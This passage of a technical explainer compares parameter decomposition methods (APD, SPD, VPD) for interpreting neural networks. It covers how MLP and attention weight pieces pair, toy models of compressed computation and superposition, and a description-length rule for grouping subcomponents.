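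This construction is theoretical, with binary inputs and guarantees that hold only for large networks. Hänni and colleagues still think real networks may do something similar, because they proved that the ANDs can also be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A network might therefore have much of this structure before training.

### Why query and key pieces are easier to join

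Attention layers also have pairs of matrices whose pieces must work together, but the problem is much simpler for the query and key matrices. To compute how much one position in the text attends to another, an attention head multiplies the first position's vector by the query matrix and the second position's vector by the key matrix. The dot product of the results is the attention score. A softmax then turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1.

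Bushnaq and colleagues split both matrices into subcomponents. If piece c of the query matrix reads position t, and piece d of the key matrix reads position s, the score is

Σ (v_c·x_t)(u_c·u_d)(v_d·x_s)

with one term for every pair. There are no neurons between the two matrices, so u_c·u_d doesn't depend on the text. The softmax comes only after all the terms have been added. Removing one pair's term changes the score by exactly that amount, whatever the other pairs do.

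The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Each pair of query and key pieces therefore has a separate fixed strength for each head and each distance between the two positions. These strengths can still be computed from the weights and listed. The model's second attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0) uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs.

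One pair in that layer stood out because its link was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution to the scores, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. An MLP has no equivalent list of fixed strengths unless its gates stay constant.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless score pairs in MLPs using a fixed product that leaves out D(x). The score is q_j·u_i multiplied by the average of v_i·x over all positions in a text corpus, with v_i·x counted as zero wherever either piece is inactive. It also depends, then, on how often the two pieces are active together. They use the same kind of score to link the value and output matrices of attention. It fits better there because the step between those matrices is only a weighted sum over positions.

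In the three-neuron example at x = (1, −2), with all pieces active, the same product gives −1 for the effect of input-side piece 2 on the first output. The corresponding term in the exact formula is 0, and the piece's true effect is −0.5. Cao and colleagues use their scores to rank candidate links, and they check selected links in other ways, including by editing the weights. A ranking can be useful even when the scores have the wrong size, but it may miss links that depend on a gate.

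### MLPs with three matrices

In the gated MLPs of many newer models, the second input matrix, W_gate, gives each neuron a third weight vector. The three are, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector. In the SwiGLU version, the layer computes

W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) is z times a sigmoid, a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it looks much like GELU.

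The coupling formula keeps its form, but the entries of D(x) are now the values of SiLU(W_gate x), which can be larger than 1 or slightly negative. The pieces of W_in no longer affect D(x), so removing one changes the layer's output by exactly its term in the formula. The problem in the three-neuron example therefore can't arise for these pieces.

The problem moves to W_gate. Suppose one piece of W_gate writes 3 to a neuron and another writes −3. SiLU(0) is 0, so whatever W_in writes to the neuron is multiplied by a factor of 0, and the neuron outputs 0. Without the second piece, the factor would be SiLU(3), or about 2.86, but the gradient predicts only 1.5 because the slope of SiLU at zero is 0.5.

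To describe the whole mechanism, W_gate must be split as well. Write its pieces as r_k s_kᵀ, where s_k reads the layer's input and r_k writes to the neurons. Leaving out biases, the output becomes a sum over triples:

Σ p_j C_ijk(x) (s_k·x)(v_i·x)

The coupling C_ijk(x) is a sum over all neurons. Each neuron contributes the product of its entries in q_j, u_i and r_k and its sigmoid factor. A triple matters only if all three pieces use the same neurons. With 1,000 pieces in each matrix, there would be a billion triples, compared with a million pairs in a plain MLP.

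The entries for a single matrix can be misleading, however. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a neuron's weights in W_in by a number and dividing its weights in W_out by the same number leaves a SwiGLU layer's function unchanged. This does change the gradients of the two sets of weights, in opposite directions. The coupling stays the same because it multiplies the entries of u_i and q_j at each neuron, so the two factors cancel. A rule based only on the size of u_i could group the pieces differently in two layers that compute the same function.

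No published parameter decomposition appears to have grouped the pieces of all three matrices in a trained gated MLP. VPD decomposes a model with plain MLPs. Cao and colleagues worked on Gemma-2-2B, which has gated MLPs, but decomposed only the output matrix of one layer.

The closest work changes the architecture. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies gated MLPs without the SiLU, so the layer multiplies the outputs of its two input matrices. The sigmoid factor disappears from C_ijk, so the couplings are fixed, as they are for query and key pieces. All three matrices then combine into one three-dimensional array that describes how each pair of inputs affects each output.

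For any chosen output direction, this array gives a square matrix, which can be split into its eigenvectors. The output along that direction is a weighted sum of the terms (v·x)², one for each eigenvector v, so each write direction has its own set of read directions. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues could keep only a handful of eigenvectors per digit with almost no loss of accuracy. They also found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not". Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU in language modelling, but the method requires them, so it can't be applied exactly to existing SwiGLU models.

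guydar suggests a way to connect the two. A SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer in which each neuron's term is multiplied by a sigmoid factor between 0 and 1, much as SPD multiplies each piece by a mask. Every term already joins a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. One could start from these terms, make several slightly different copies of each, and train them with SPD's losses until each does a single job. The blog post presents this as a project proposal, and guydar hasn't tested it.

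## What toy models with known answers show about pairing

A toy model is a network small enough that researchers know in advance, or think they know, which mechanisms it contains, so they can check a decomposition against those mechanisms. The most useful toy model for pairing is one on which APD and SPD disagree. Both methods found one piece of W_in for each feature, but APD also gave each feature its own part of W_out, whereas in SPD's decomposition all the features share W_out.

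### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built the model to test APD on a network that seems to perform more computations than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation. It has 100 input features, each a number between −1 and 1, and most of them are zero on any one input. A fixed random matrix gives each feature its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output to it. The network then reads 100 outputs from the stream along the same fixed directions. The target for output i is

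x_i + ReLU(x_i)

The residual stream already carries x_i, so the MLP only has to add ReLU(x_i). One neuron per feature would do this perfectly, but there are only half as many neurons as features. The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 0.167 when it is active, so the average over all features is 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, and it spread each feature over several neurons instead of ignoring half the features.

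To see which neurons serve a feature, Braun and colleagues calculate

(W_U[i] W_out) ⊙ (W_in W_E[i])

Here W_E[i] is the direction in which feature i enters the stream, and W_U[i] is the direction along which the network reads output i. The first bracket contains the effect of each neuron on output i, and the second contains the effect of feature i on each neuron. Multiplying them entry by entry gives 50 neuron contributions. If feature 7 raises a neuron by 0.5, and each unit of that neuron's activity raises output 7 by 0.4, the neuron's contribution is 0.2. The 50 contributions are the terms that the coupling formula sums when every gate is open.

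### Where APD and SPD disagree

Braun and colleagues trained 130 APD components, because some always end up unused. They found components that each computed the function for one feature, using the same neurons as the original network. Each of these components included part of W_in and part of W_out.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the same model and also found 100 pieces of W_in, one per feature. When they set one feature to 0.75 and the rest to zero, only that feature's piece of W_in had high causal importance. W_out split into 50 pieces, many of which were important whichever feature was active. Since W_out has rank 50, they concluded that the 50 pieces are one component, the whole matrix. The individual pieces have no meaning of their own, because any other 50 that add up to W_out would do equally well.

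The answer for W_out was not really known beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues say that both outcomes had seemed possible to them. They give several reasons for thinking that APD was wrong, and they blame its setting for k, the number of components it may use on an input. A simple case shows how k could cause the error. Suppose one feature is active and k is 1. A component for the feature and a shared component for W_out would take two places, so APD has to cut W_out up and give each feature a share. (Braun and colleagues had noticed a different problem with k. On some batches it was larger than the number of active features, which spread one feature's computation over several components.)

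"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" also notes that some APD components partly computed a second feature, which SPD's masks avoid. SPD's result agreed better than APD's with a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. SPD's neuron contributions also matched those of the original network more closely and showed less shrinkage.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula tests APD and SPD differently. For APD, it uses each component's own part of both matrices, so the score depends on how APD split both. For SPD, it combines one piece of W_in with the whole of W_out, so the score depends only on how SPD split W_in.

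Braun and colleagues also had a result that seems to favor their own decomposition. With only feature 42 active, they repeatedly removed a random half of the components, and the output changed only slightly as long as the component for feature 42 stayed in place. APD's per-feature parts of W_out could apparently be removed without much harm. Working out how much harm to expect would help decide between the two decompositions.

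### Why output pieces interfere with each other

Suppose W_out is split into 100 pieces, where piece j reads the 50 neurons along q_j and writes to output j. Let h_i be the neurons' activations when only feature i is active, with strength 1. Piece j can be removed whenever feature j is absent only if q_j·h_i is zero for every i other than j. But q_j·h_j must be nonzero, or piece j would contribute nothing for feature j.

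No set of 100 pieces can meet both conditions. If one pattern were a weighted sum of the others, its own q_j would give zero on each term of the sum and therefore on the pattern itself. So all 100 patterns would have to be linearly independent, but a 50-dimensional space can contain at most 50 linearly independent vectors.

W_in doesn't have this problem because it reads from 1,000 dimensions. The 100 feature directions are linearly independent there, though not exactly orthogonal, so each read vector v_i can respond to one feature and give exactly zero for the other 99. An input-side piece for an absent feature then writes nothing to the neurons, so removing it has no effect.

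The interference on the output side is also large. The readings q_j·h_i form a 100 × 100 matrix, which has rank at most 50 because everything passes through 50 neurons. For any such matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most 50 times the sum of all the squared entries. If every feature's reading of its own pattern is 1, the diagonal sums to 100, so the squared entries must sum to at least 100²/50 = 200. The diagonal contributes 100 of this, so the off-diagonal entries, which are the interference, contribute at least 100.

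The other 100 is leakage. On average, the squared leaks from one active feature into the 99 other outputs add up to at least 1, which is also the square of the feature's own signal. If a total of 1 were spread evenly, each leak would be about 0.1.

Removing the 99 output pieces that the active feature supposedly doesn't need eliminates all the leaks, which brings the network closer to its training target. But SPD compares the result with the original network's output, which includes the leaks, and the squared difference is as large as the squared signal. With SPD's random masks, the expected squared difference is a third of that. In the pentagon example of superposition, a ReLU after the readout removed small errors of this kind. Here only the final readout follows W_out, so every leak contributes to the difference.

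This supports SPD's answer for this model, but the argument depends on the size of the error and doesn't show that per-feature output pieces can never work. A leak of 0.1 in each output is also consistent with the slight changes that Braun and colleagues saw. The same calculation for 10,000 features and 5,000 neurons gives the same total leakage, but each leak is only about 0.01, which a later layer with a threshold could easily filter out. Since Bushnaq and colleagues want VPD to tolerate such noise, per-feature output pieces might be acceptable in a large model even though they fail in this one.

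In the toy model, each feature has its own input-side subcomponent, which writes a pattern to the neurons. The whole of W_out, which the features share, turns that pattern into an output, so no single output-side subcomponent pairs with the input-side one.

Multiplying feature i's neuron pattern by all of W_out still gives what that feature's computation writes, which is a large value for output i and small leaks into the other outputs. A transcoder latent that reproduced the MLP's response to feature i would have this product as its write direction. It would describe the input and output correctly, but not the fact that all 100 features use the same second step.

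### A linear map in the middle

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the idea of a shared linear map more directly in the SPD paper. They took the five-feature toy model of superposition and inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes everything through unchanged, between its compression and recovery steps. They expected five pieces for the compression matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix, which every input needs. SPD found exactly these seven, although it had 20 available for each matrix. In a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, it found 40 and 10. APD failed on this model.

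One might still want five pieces of the identity matrix, one for each feature that passes through it. The pentagon shows why SPD doesn't accept them. Let f_1 to f_5 be its five directions. The identity matrix equals

0.4 (f_1 f_1ᵀ + f_2 f_2ᵀ + f_3 f_3ᵀ + f_4 f_4ᵀ + f_5 f_5ᵀ)

so five pieces can add up to it. But when only feature 1 is active, its own piece passes on just 0.4 of the signal. The other four pieces supply the remaining 0.6, so they can't be removed. Making each piece strong enough to work alone would mean dropping the factor 0.4, and the pieces would then add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix.

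A transcoder isn't constrained by that sum. It could use five latents at full strength, each with a threshold that keeps it inactive for the other features. With more latents, it could assign one to each common combination of features, or to each range of strengths, and so use fewer latents per input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder can keep splitting a linear map this way as long as it has spare latents, whereas SPD can't because its pieces must add up to the original weights. The experiment confirms only the claim about SPD, and the claim about transcoders rests on their argument.

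SPD also recovered the five compression pieces accurately. Their directions matched the columns of the original matrix almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1% on average. In the version without the identity matrix, APD's pieces were about 11% too short.

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

The compressed-computation model also comes in deeper versions, which have about the same number of neurons divided among two or three MLPs. A feature's computation can then use neurons in every layer. SPD gave the same kind of answer each time:

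| Toy model | Private pieces | Pieces of the shared linear map |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP, 50 neurons | 100 | 50 |
| Two MLPs, 25 neurons each | 100 in each W_in | 50 over both W_out matrices |
| Three MLPs, 17 neurons each | 102 in each W_in | 51 over all three W_out matrices |
| Five features, hidden identity matrix | 5 | 2 |
| Forty features, hidden identity matrix | 40 | 10 |

In the two-layer model, the mechanism for a feature therefore includes one input-side piece from each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the 50 output-side pieces as a single component that spans both layers, because all of them are important for every feature.

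The input half of this grouping is well supported, because two pieces in different layers that are both needed for feature 12 and for nothing else very probably belong together. The output half is less certain. Pieces needed on every input will always appear together, whether they form one mechanism or several unrelated ones, so the pattern of importances could not show that the two W_out matrices were separate components.

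The deeper models also show that a later nonlinearity is not always enough to make W_out split. The first MLP's output reaches the second MLP's ReLUs, but the residual stream also carries it directly to the final readout, where any leak still affects the model's output.

In both deeper models, the results depended partly on the random starting point. In the two-layer model, SPD's neuron contributions were systematically slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. APD had decomposed the two-layer model with more errors than the one-layer model, and it worked poorly on anything deeper.

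### What happens when the sparsity penalty is too strong

With one feature active, the one-layer model needs 51 pieces, one on the input side and 50 on the output side, because the features share an output map. If each feature also had its own output piece, two would be enough. SPD's penalty on importances therefore always favors splitting W_out by feature, and only the ablation test prevents this.

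Bushnaq and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty. When it was too weak, several pieces of W_in were important for the same feature. At a middle setting, they got the 100 and 50 pieces described above. When it was too strong, W_out broke into about one piece per feature, much as in APD. However, many of the pieces also had small importances for other features, and the importance of each feature's own piece fell far below 1. The network with masked pieces then reproduced the original output poorly.

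The VPD paper traces the splitting to SPD's slightly negative importances, which largely removes the concern that the shared W_out depends on choosing the right penalty. When the network that predicts an importance outputs a negative number, setting it to 0 would leave no gradient, and the subcomponent might never recover. SPD therefore kept one hundredth of the number, so that −5 became an importance of −0.05. The ablation mask could then be negative too, so SPD sometimes subtracted a small multiple of a subcomponent instead of only removing it.

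VPD sets the importance to exactly 0 in these cases. It uses the slope of one hundredth only to calculate gradients that would raise the importance again. This is a straight-through estimator, which takes the gradient from a different function than the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that with this estimator, the false splitting of W_out largely disappears even under a strong penalty.

### Whether there can be more pieces than dimensions

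In the online discussion of SPD, a reader saw the 50 output pieces as a failure of the method. The reader believed that SPD can never find more live pieces in a matrix than the larger of its two dimensions. If an MLP with 100 inputs, 200 neurons and 100 outputs worked on 500 concepts, SPD could not separate them. The reader later allowed that the limit might apply only where no nonlinearity follows the matrix, but argued that SPD would still have trouble with the output side of every MLP in a transformer, because every W_out has a direct path to the output through the residual stream. The reader also said that W_out was the only interesting part of the toy model and that SPD had revealed nothing about it.

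An SPD author replied that there is no such limit. None of the paper's toy models shows this directly, but he had found far more live pieces in one matrix of a small language model than the matrix's larger dimension, a result he called very preliminary. He also thought the reader had W_out backwards. When a network with a residual stream computes in superposition, its best option is often to use W_out as one linear map, because most alternatives add a lot of noise. If the network does that, SPD should show it. He had once assumed the opposite, and the SPD paper thanks Linda Linsefors for correcting earlier work on this kind of interference.

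Both are partly right. If nothing filters a matrix's output and no error is acceptable, the argument about independent patterns holds, and the matrix can have only as many freely removable pieces as it has input dimensions. For W_out, that is the number of neurons. A threshold after the matrix, or some tolerance for noise, removes this limit. The compression matrix in the toy model of superposition has rank two but five separate pieces, and W_in in the compressed-computation model has rank 50 but 100 pieces. In both cases, though, the input space has enough dimensions for all the pieces.

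VPD's decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model doesn't settle the matter either. It started with 3,584 pieces for each W_out, which reads from 3,072 neurons, so it could have ended with more pieces than neurons. But at the end of training, the second and third layers had only 848 and 1,943 live pieces across all six of their matrices. The first and last layers had 3,709 and 3,472, so W_out could have had more than 3,072 in either layer only if the other five matrices had very few in total.

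### Whether the model computes in superposition at all

All of this assumes that the compressed-computation model really computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that it probably doesn't. The trouble comes from the fixed embedding. Because the 100 feature directions are not exactly at right angles, reading feature i from the residual stream also picks up a little of every other active feature. The target contains none of this, so the MLP gains by correcting it. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the MLP alone on the target

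ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the features. They then varied M. Without it, the network never did better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. With a random M in place of the original one, it did better again, and up to a point the loss fell further as M grew. When they trained a network with M and then continued the training without it, the loss went straight back to the naive level. So the network's advantage came from correcting the mixed-in features and not from computing extra ReLUs.

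The table of readings helps explain this. Without M or any biases, and with one feature active at strength 1, the ideal table has 1 everywhere on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Fifty neurons can only produce a table of rank at most 50, and the closest such table has a total squared error of 50. The naive solution, which ignores 50 features, has the same error, so no arrangement of the neurons can beat it. With M, some directions in the space of features affect the target more than others, and the network can lower its error by using its neurons for those directions. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' read and write directions lie mostly within the 50 most important directions of M, although they could not fully explain the trained network.

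This makes the model a weaker test of pairing without overturning the result. SPD still correctly described how the network uses its weights, and the argument for a shared W_out requires only 100 patterns on 50 neurons. But the model can't show how SPD would handle real computation in superposition. In the forum discussion, the SPD author agreed that the model is not as good a test as the team had hoped.

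*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) may provide a better toy model. It removes the residual connection, which also removes M, and trains the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of its square. An error of 1 in a single output adds 1 to either loss. A hundred errors of 0.1 also add 1 to the squared loss, but only 0.01 to the fourth-power loss. The new loss therefore favors small errors on many outputs over large errors from ignoring a few features. The trained network handled all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the naive solution.

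In this model, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the largest output always belonged to the second feature. The link between input and output therefore depends mainly on which neurons are active, and much less on exactly how strongly each one activates.

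W_out in this network is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of W_in. The pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing W_in, and calculating it takes all 100 sets of neurons together, which fits the idea of a shared output half. But the pseudoinverse also looks much like the transpose of W_in, so the network reads output i from roughly the same neurons that feature i activates, which looks more like 100 matched pairs.

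The leaks remain, however, and the network limits them by keeping all its outputs somewhat too low. The leaks' squares must still sum to at least the square of the signal, so SPD would probably leave W_out whole if it compared outputs by squared error. With fourth-power error, the leaks would add little to the error, and 100 separate output pieces might pass the test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try APD and SPD on this network.

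## Grouping subcomponents by when they are needed together

In the toy models, researchers could group the pieces by inspection. For example, the 50 pieces of W_out mattered whichever feature was active, so they counted as one component. The SPD paper planned a general rule, grouping pieces "if they tend to co-activate together", but left the algorithm for later. The 67-million-parameter model has about 10,000 live pieces in 24 matrices, which form about 50 million possible pairs, so grouping them requires an explicit method.

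The VPD paper (Bushnaq et al.) groups subcomponents using only a record of which ones matter at which positions in a text. It looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of that record.

### From importances to groups

The algorithm first labels each subcomponent active at a position if its causal importance there is above 0.01, and inactive otherwise. This threshold is low, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0.02 counts as fully active even though removing 98% of it would not harm the model.

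A group is active wherever at least one of its subcomponents is active. If the model works under every way of ablating the subcomponents separately, it also works under ablating them together, so a group with no active subcomponents is safe to remove.

The algorithm then counts the positions at which each group is active. Write s_i for this count, r_i for the number of pieces in group i, and k for the number of groups. The cost of a grouping is

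Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where the sum runs over all groups and α is a constant that the researcher chooses.

The first term is the number of bits needed to tell a reader who already has the full list of groups which ones are active at each position. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 groups. The second term, α r_i, stands for the length of the numbers in each active group, which a reader without the list would need to understand a single position. The first term favors large groups because fewer of them have to be named, while the second favors small groups because a large group often includes subcomponents that do nothing at that position.

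α is not a literal length. An MLP piece in this model contains 3,840 numbers, so even one bit per number would make α 3,840. Bushnaq and colleagues treat α as a statement of how much each description matters to the person doing the interpreting. It also gives every piece the same weight, although a query piece has only 1,536 numbers.

Suppose an input-side piece for the question about France's capital and an output-side piece for "Paris" are each active at 100 positions, 90 of which they share. Let α be 10 and k be 10,000, so log₂ k is about 13.3. As separate groups, the two pieces have a total description length of 200 × (13.3 + 10), or about 4,660. A merged group contains both pieces and is active at 110 positions, so its description length is 110 × (13.3 + 20), or about 3,660, which is about 1,000 less.

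The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It calculates how much each possible merge would change the cost, makes one merge, and repeats.

The paper's formula for this change appears to contain a notation error. For the merged group's count it uses s_ij, which the paper has just defined as the number of positions where both groups are active. The calculation needs the number of positions where either group is active, which is 110 in the example, not 90. With the "both" count, two pieces that are never active together would form a group with a count of zero and therefore no cost, so merging unrelated pieces would always appear to reduce the total cost. The paper's later condition on α also follows only from the "either" count.

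Always choosing the lowest-cost merge could lead to a grouping that no single merge improves, even though a better grouping exists. The algorithm therefore ranks all pairs from lowest to highest cost and picks one at random, with each pair 0.82 times as likely to be picked as the one ranked just above it. The top-ranked pair has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 63% chance. Two runs can thus produce somewhat different groups.

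The algorithm merges groups until all the pieces are in a single group. It then goes back to the step at which further merges began to raise the cost and takes the groups at that step as the components.

### When a merge pays

The cost formula implies a simple rule for any two groups. Let s_ij now mean only the number of positions where both are active. At each of these positions, merging saves one name, so the total saving is s_ij log₂ k. Wherever only one of the groups is active, the description must now include the other group's pieces for no reason. This adds

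α [(s_j − s_ij) r_i + (s_i − s_ij) r_j]

to the cost. (The rule ignores a small further saving, which matters mainly for rare pieces.)

Take two single pieces that are active equally often, at s positions each, and let c be the chance that one is active given that the other is. The saving is c s log₂ k and the added cost is 2α(1 − c)s. Merging therefore pays if

α < [c / (1 − c)] · log₂(k) / 2

Bushnaq and colleagues give this condition as a guide to choosing α, based on how much overlap should be enough to join two pieces. With 10,000 groups, α must be below about 60 to join pieces with c = 0.9, and below 6.6 to join pieces with c = 0.5.

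The two sides of an MLP often won't be equally active, however. Suppose that a rare input-side piece is active only where a common output-side piece is, at a fraction f of that piece's positions. The rare piece never occurs alone, so the only added cost is for describing it at the common piece's other positions. Merging now pays if

α < [f / (1 − f)] · log₂ k

The table gives both limits for 10,000 groups. The overlap is c for the equally common pieces and f for the rare and common ones.

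| Overlap | Two equally common pieces merge if α is below | A rare piece merges with a common one if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 658 | 1,315 |
| 90% | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Suppose "Paris" is the answer to many kinds of question, and the question about France's capital accounts for 1% of the positions where the output-side piece is active. Whenever the input-side piece is active, the output-side piece is too, so the lookup always uses both. The algorithm will still keep the two pieces separate unless α is below 0.13. With the earlier α of 10 and counts of 100 and 10,000, merging them would save about 1,330 in names but add 99,000 in needless descriptions.

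Choosing a lower α doesn't solve this. At 0.13, any two equally common pieces that share 2% of their positions would also merge. The shared output half would also merge with too many pieces. Suppose a hundred input-side pieces each account for 1% of its positions. Once the first has joined, the merged group is active at exactly the same positions as the output half alone, so the limit for the second is practically unchanged, and so on for all hundred. The output half therefore either stays by itself or ends up in one large group with all the mechanisms it serves. No value of α gives a hundred groups that each contain one input-side piece and the shared output half.

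The algorithm puts each piece in exactly one group, so the groups add up to the original weights, just as the pieces do. If the "Paris" piece belonged to a hundred components, it would have to be divided among them or counted a hundred times. But the one-group rule also means that an output half shared by several mechanisms can be part of at most one of them. In the toy models, every feature's computation runs through the rank-50 output component, but that component belongs to none of those computations.

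These limits leave out the further saving mentioned above. Every merge reduces the number of groups by one, which slightly shortens every name at every position. The total saving is about 1.44 times the average count of a group, whichever two groups merge. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this saving out of their guide by treating log₂(k − 1) as log₂ k. The saving hardly matters for common pieces. If the "Paris" piece is 20 times as common as the average group, including the saving raises the limit from 0.13 to only 0.2, though for a piece of average frequency the limit would be 1.6.

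For rare pieces, the saving can be large enough to justify a merge even when the pieces are never active together. Suppose two such pieces are each a tenth as common as the average group. Merging them adds 0.2α times the average count and saves 1.44 times that count, so it gives a net saving for any α below 7.2. A researcher who sets α to 6.6, intending to join equally common pieces that share half their positions, would therefore also join these rare pieces, which share none. Pieces a hundred times rarer than average could form groups of about ten in this way, so the rarest groups need checking before anyone interprets them as mechanisms.

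### Active together but not connected

The cost depends only on when pieces are active. It contains neither u_i nor q_j, so it doesn't measure whether an input-side piece writes to the neurons that an output-side piece reads. Suppose one piece of W_in helps the model recognize the end of a sentence, and a piece of W_out at the same position helps it predict a capital letter from other evidence. The two could have a coupling of zero but be active at almost the same positions, so the algorithm would join them as readily as a pair in which one drives the other.

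Cao and colleagues score links between pieces instead of grouping them. Their score avoids this error because it includes the overlap q_j·u_i, so pieces that are active together but have no overlap score zero. It can also link a specialized piece to a shared one.

For example, they decomposed each of the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers, into 6,144 pieces. In the MLP of layer 7, one input-side piece is active in contexts involving the television networks NBC, ABC and Fox. The output-side piece it links to most strongly is active in news contexts more broadly. If the output-side piece is ten times as common as the input-side one, the description-length method would join them only for α below about 1.5. A link has no such limit, and the same output-side piece can have links to many other pieces.

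There is nevertheless good evidence that joint activity carries a lot of information. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten similarity measures on 20 published decompositions of toy MLPs, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner fixed the number of groups at the correct value and scored each result against mechanisms derived from the weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

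Fisher similarity, which compares pieces by their effects on the output, scored −0.01, although Mayner had predicted it would do best. Joint activity based on the full importances, with no threshold, scored 0.99. With a threshold of 0.1 it scored 0.98, and with VPD's threshold of 0.01 it scored 0.76. The size of that last drop is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.68 to no loss. The drop still suggests that very small importances can blur the groups, and raising the threshold is easy to try.

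The VPD part of this test gives little evidence about joining pieces across an MLP's input and output matrices. Mayner excluded all ten output matrices in the five VPD decompositions because they failed a check on how well their pieces aligned with the model's outputs. This part therefore tested only whether the method joins pieces of W_in from different layers that serve the same feature.

Mayner separately tested joint activity and Fisher similarity on 27 artificial decompositions with known groups. Joint activity scored no better than chance, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36. Grouping by activity can only be as good as the importances it uses, and in these decompositions the importances contained no usable information about the groups.

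Mayner also tested the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows the correct groups, by measuring how well the model's predictions survived when only some of the groups remained. With 1,024 groups, grouping by joint activity preserved the predictions better than two gradient-based methods did. The groups based on joint activity also captured specific behaviors more fully. On one text that should continue with a closing parenthesis, removing the relevant groups lowered the log-probability of the parenthesis by 18.3, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for the other two methods. But removing the groups based on joint activity also disturbed unrelated text more, so they may include pieces with wider uses. These comparisons support joint activity over gradients as a basis for grouping, but they don't test VPD's rule for when to stop merging or show that groups are better than single pieces.

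### Mechanisms that span several positions

VPD's algorithm counts two subcomponents as active together only if they are active at the same position in the text. An MLP processes each position separately, so this restriction doesn't prevent the algorithm from joining subcomponents across the MLP's input and output matrices. The restriction does matter for mechanisms that also include attention.

In a clear example from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a small attention-only network on sequences in which one special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The network must predict the token that followed the first appearance. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends to it and stores information about it. In the second layer, the final token attends to the position where that information is stored and copies the token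 there.

They used SPD to recover this circuit, and the active pieces fall at three different positions:

| Position | Matrices with active pieces |
|---|---|
| First special token | First-layer key and value |
| Token after it | First-layer query, second-layer key and value |
| Final special token | Second-layer query |

Each query piece works with a key piece at another position, so counting joint activity only within the same position gives no reason to join them. The two-step circuit would therefore be split into at least three groups. Bushnaq and colleagues note this problem, using the same kind of circuit, an induction head, as their example. Counting joint activity across positions would help, but it would require choosing which pairs of positions to compare, and a text of 512 tokens has about 131,000 pairs.

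### Grouping after the ablation test

VPD trains and tests the pieces separately before the algorithm groups them, which gives an optimizer searching for harmful ablations far more options than a test of whole components would. If the model doesn't need two pieces on some input, the test can scale each by its own factor from 0 to 1, so the possible combinations fill a square. If the two pieces formed one component, a single factor would scale both, and the combinations would lie on the square's diagonal. With ten such pieces, there are 1,024 ways to keep or fully remove each one, compared with two if they formed a single component.

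Grouping the pieces afterwards doesn't undo this, because a group always counts as at least as necessary as its most necessary piece. In the earlier example of two pieces that add and subtract 5, each has an importance of 1, so the merged group also counts as active, even though both pieces could be removed together.

Scaling pieces separately is a stricter test than scaling them together when the pieces work side by side, such as two input-side pieces with opposite effects on the same neurons. It is no stricter in the worst case for an input-side piece and an output-side piece that work only through each other, provided the gates stay the same. Separate factors m_i and m_j multiply that pair's joint contribution by m_i m_j, while a shared factor m multiplies it by m². Either way, the scaling can remove anything from none to all of the contribution.

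Joint masks also wouldn't fix the separate output pieces that failed in the compressed-computation model, because removing an absent feature's output piece removes the leak into that feature whether or not the input-side piece is removed too. Grouping during training might allow shorter descriptions in some cases, but it wouldn't by itself turn a shared output half into matched pairs.

### How researchers have used groups so far

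Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analysis of the language model. They found that single subcomponents were usually interpretable without grouping, so they didn't prioritize tuning α. They tried few values and warn that their reported groups may not be the best ones. Where they did use groups, some collect related subcomponents for closing brackets, for example, and the plots of interactions at the neurons are sorted by group. Interpretability is a good reason to start with single subcomponents, but it doesn't show which ones work together.

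Christensen and Riggs Smith didn't use a clustering algorithm either. In the toy network, they sorted the pieces by matrix and position and worked out the circuit by hand, which was practical because five of the six matrices had only one active piece each. They also applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods.

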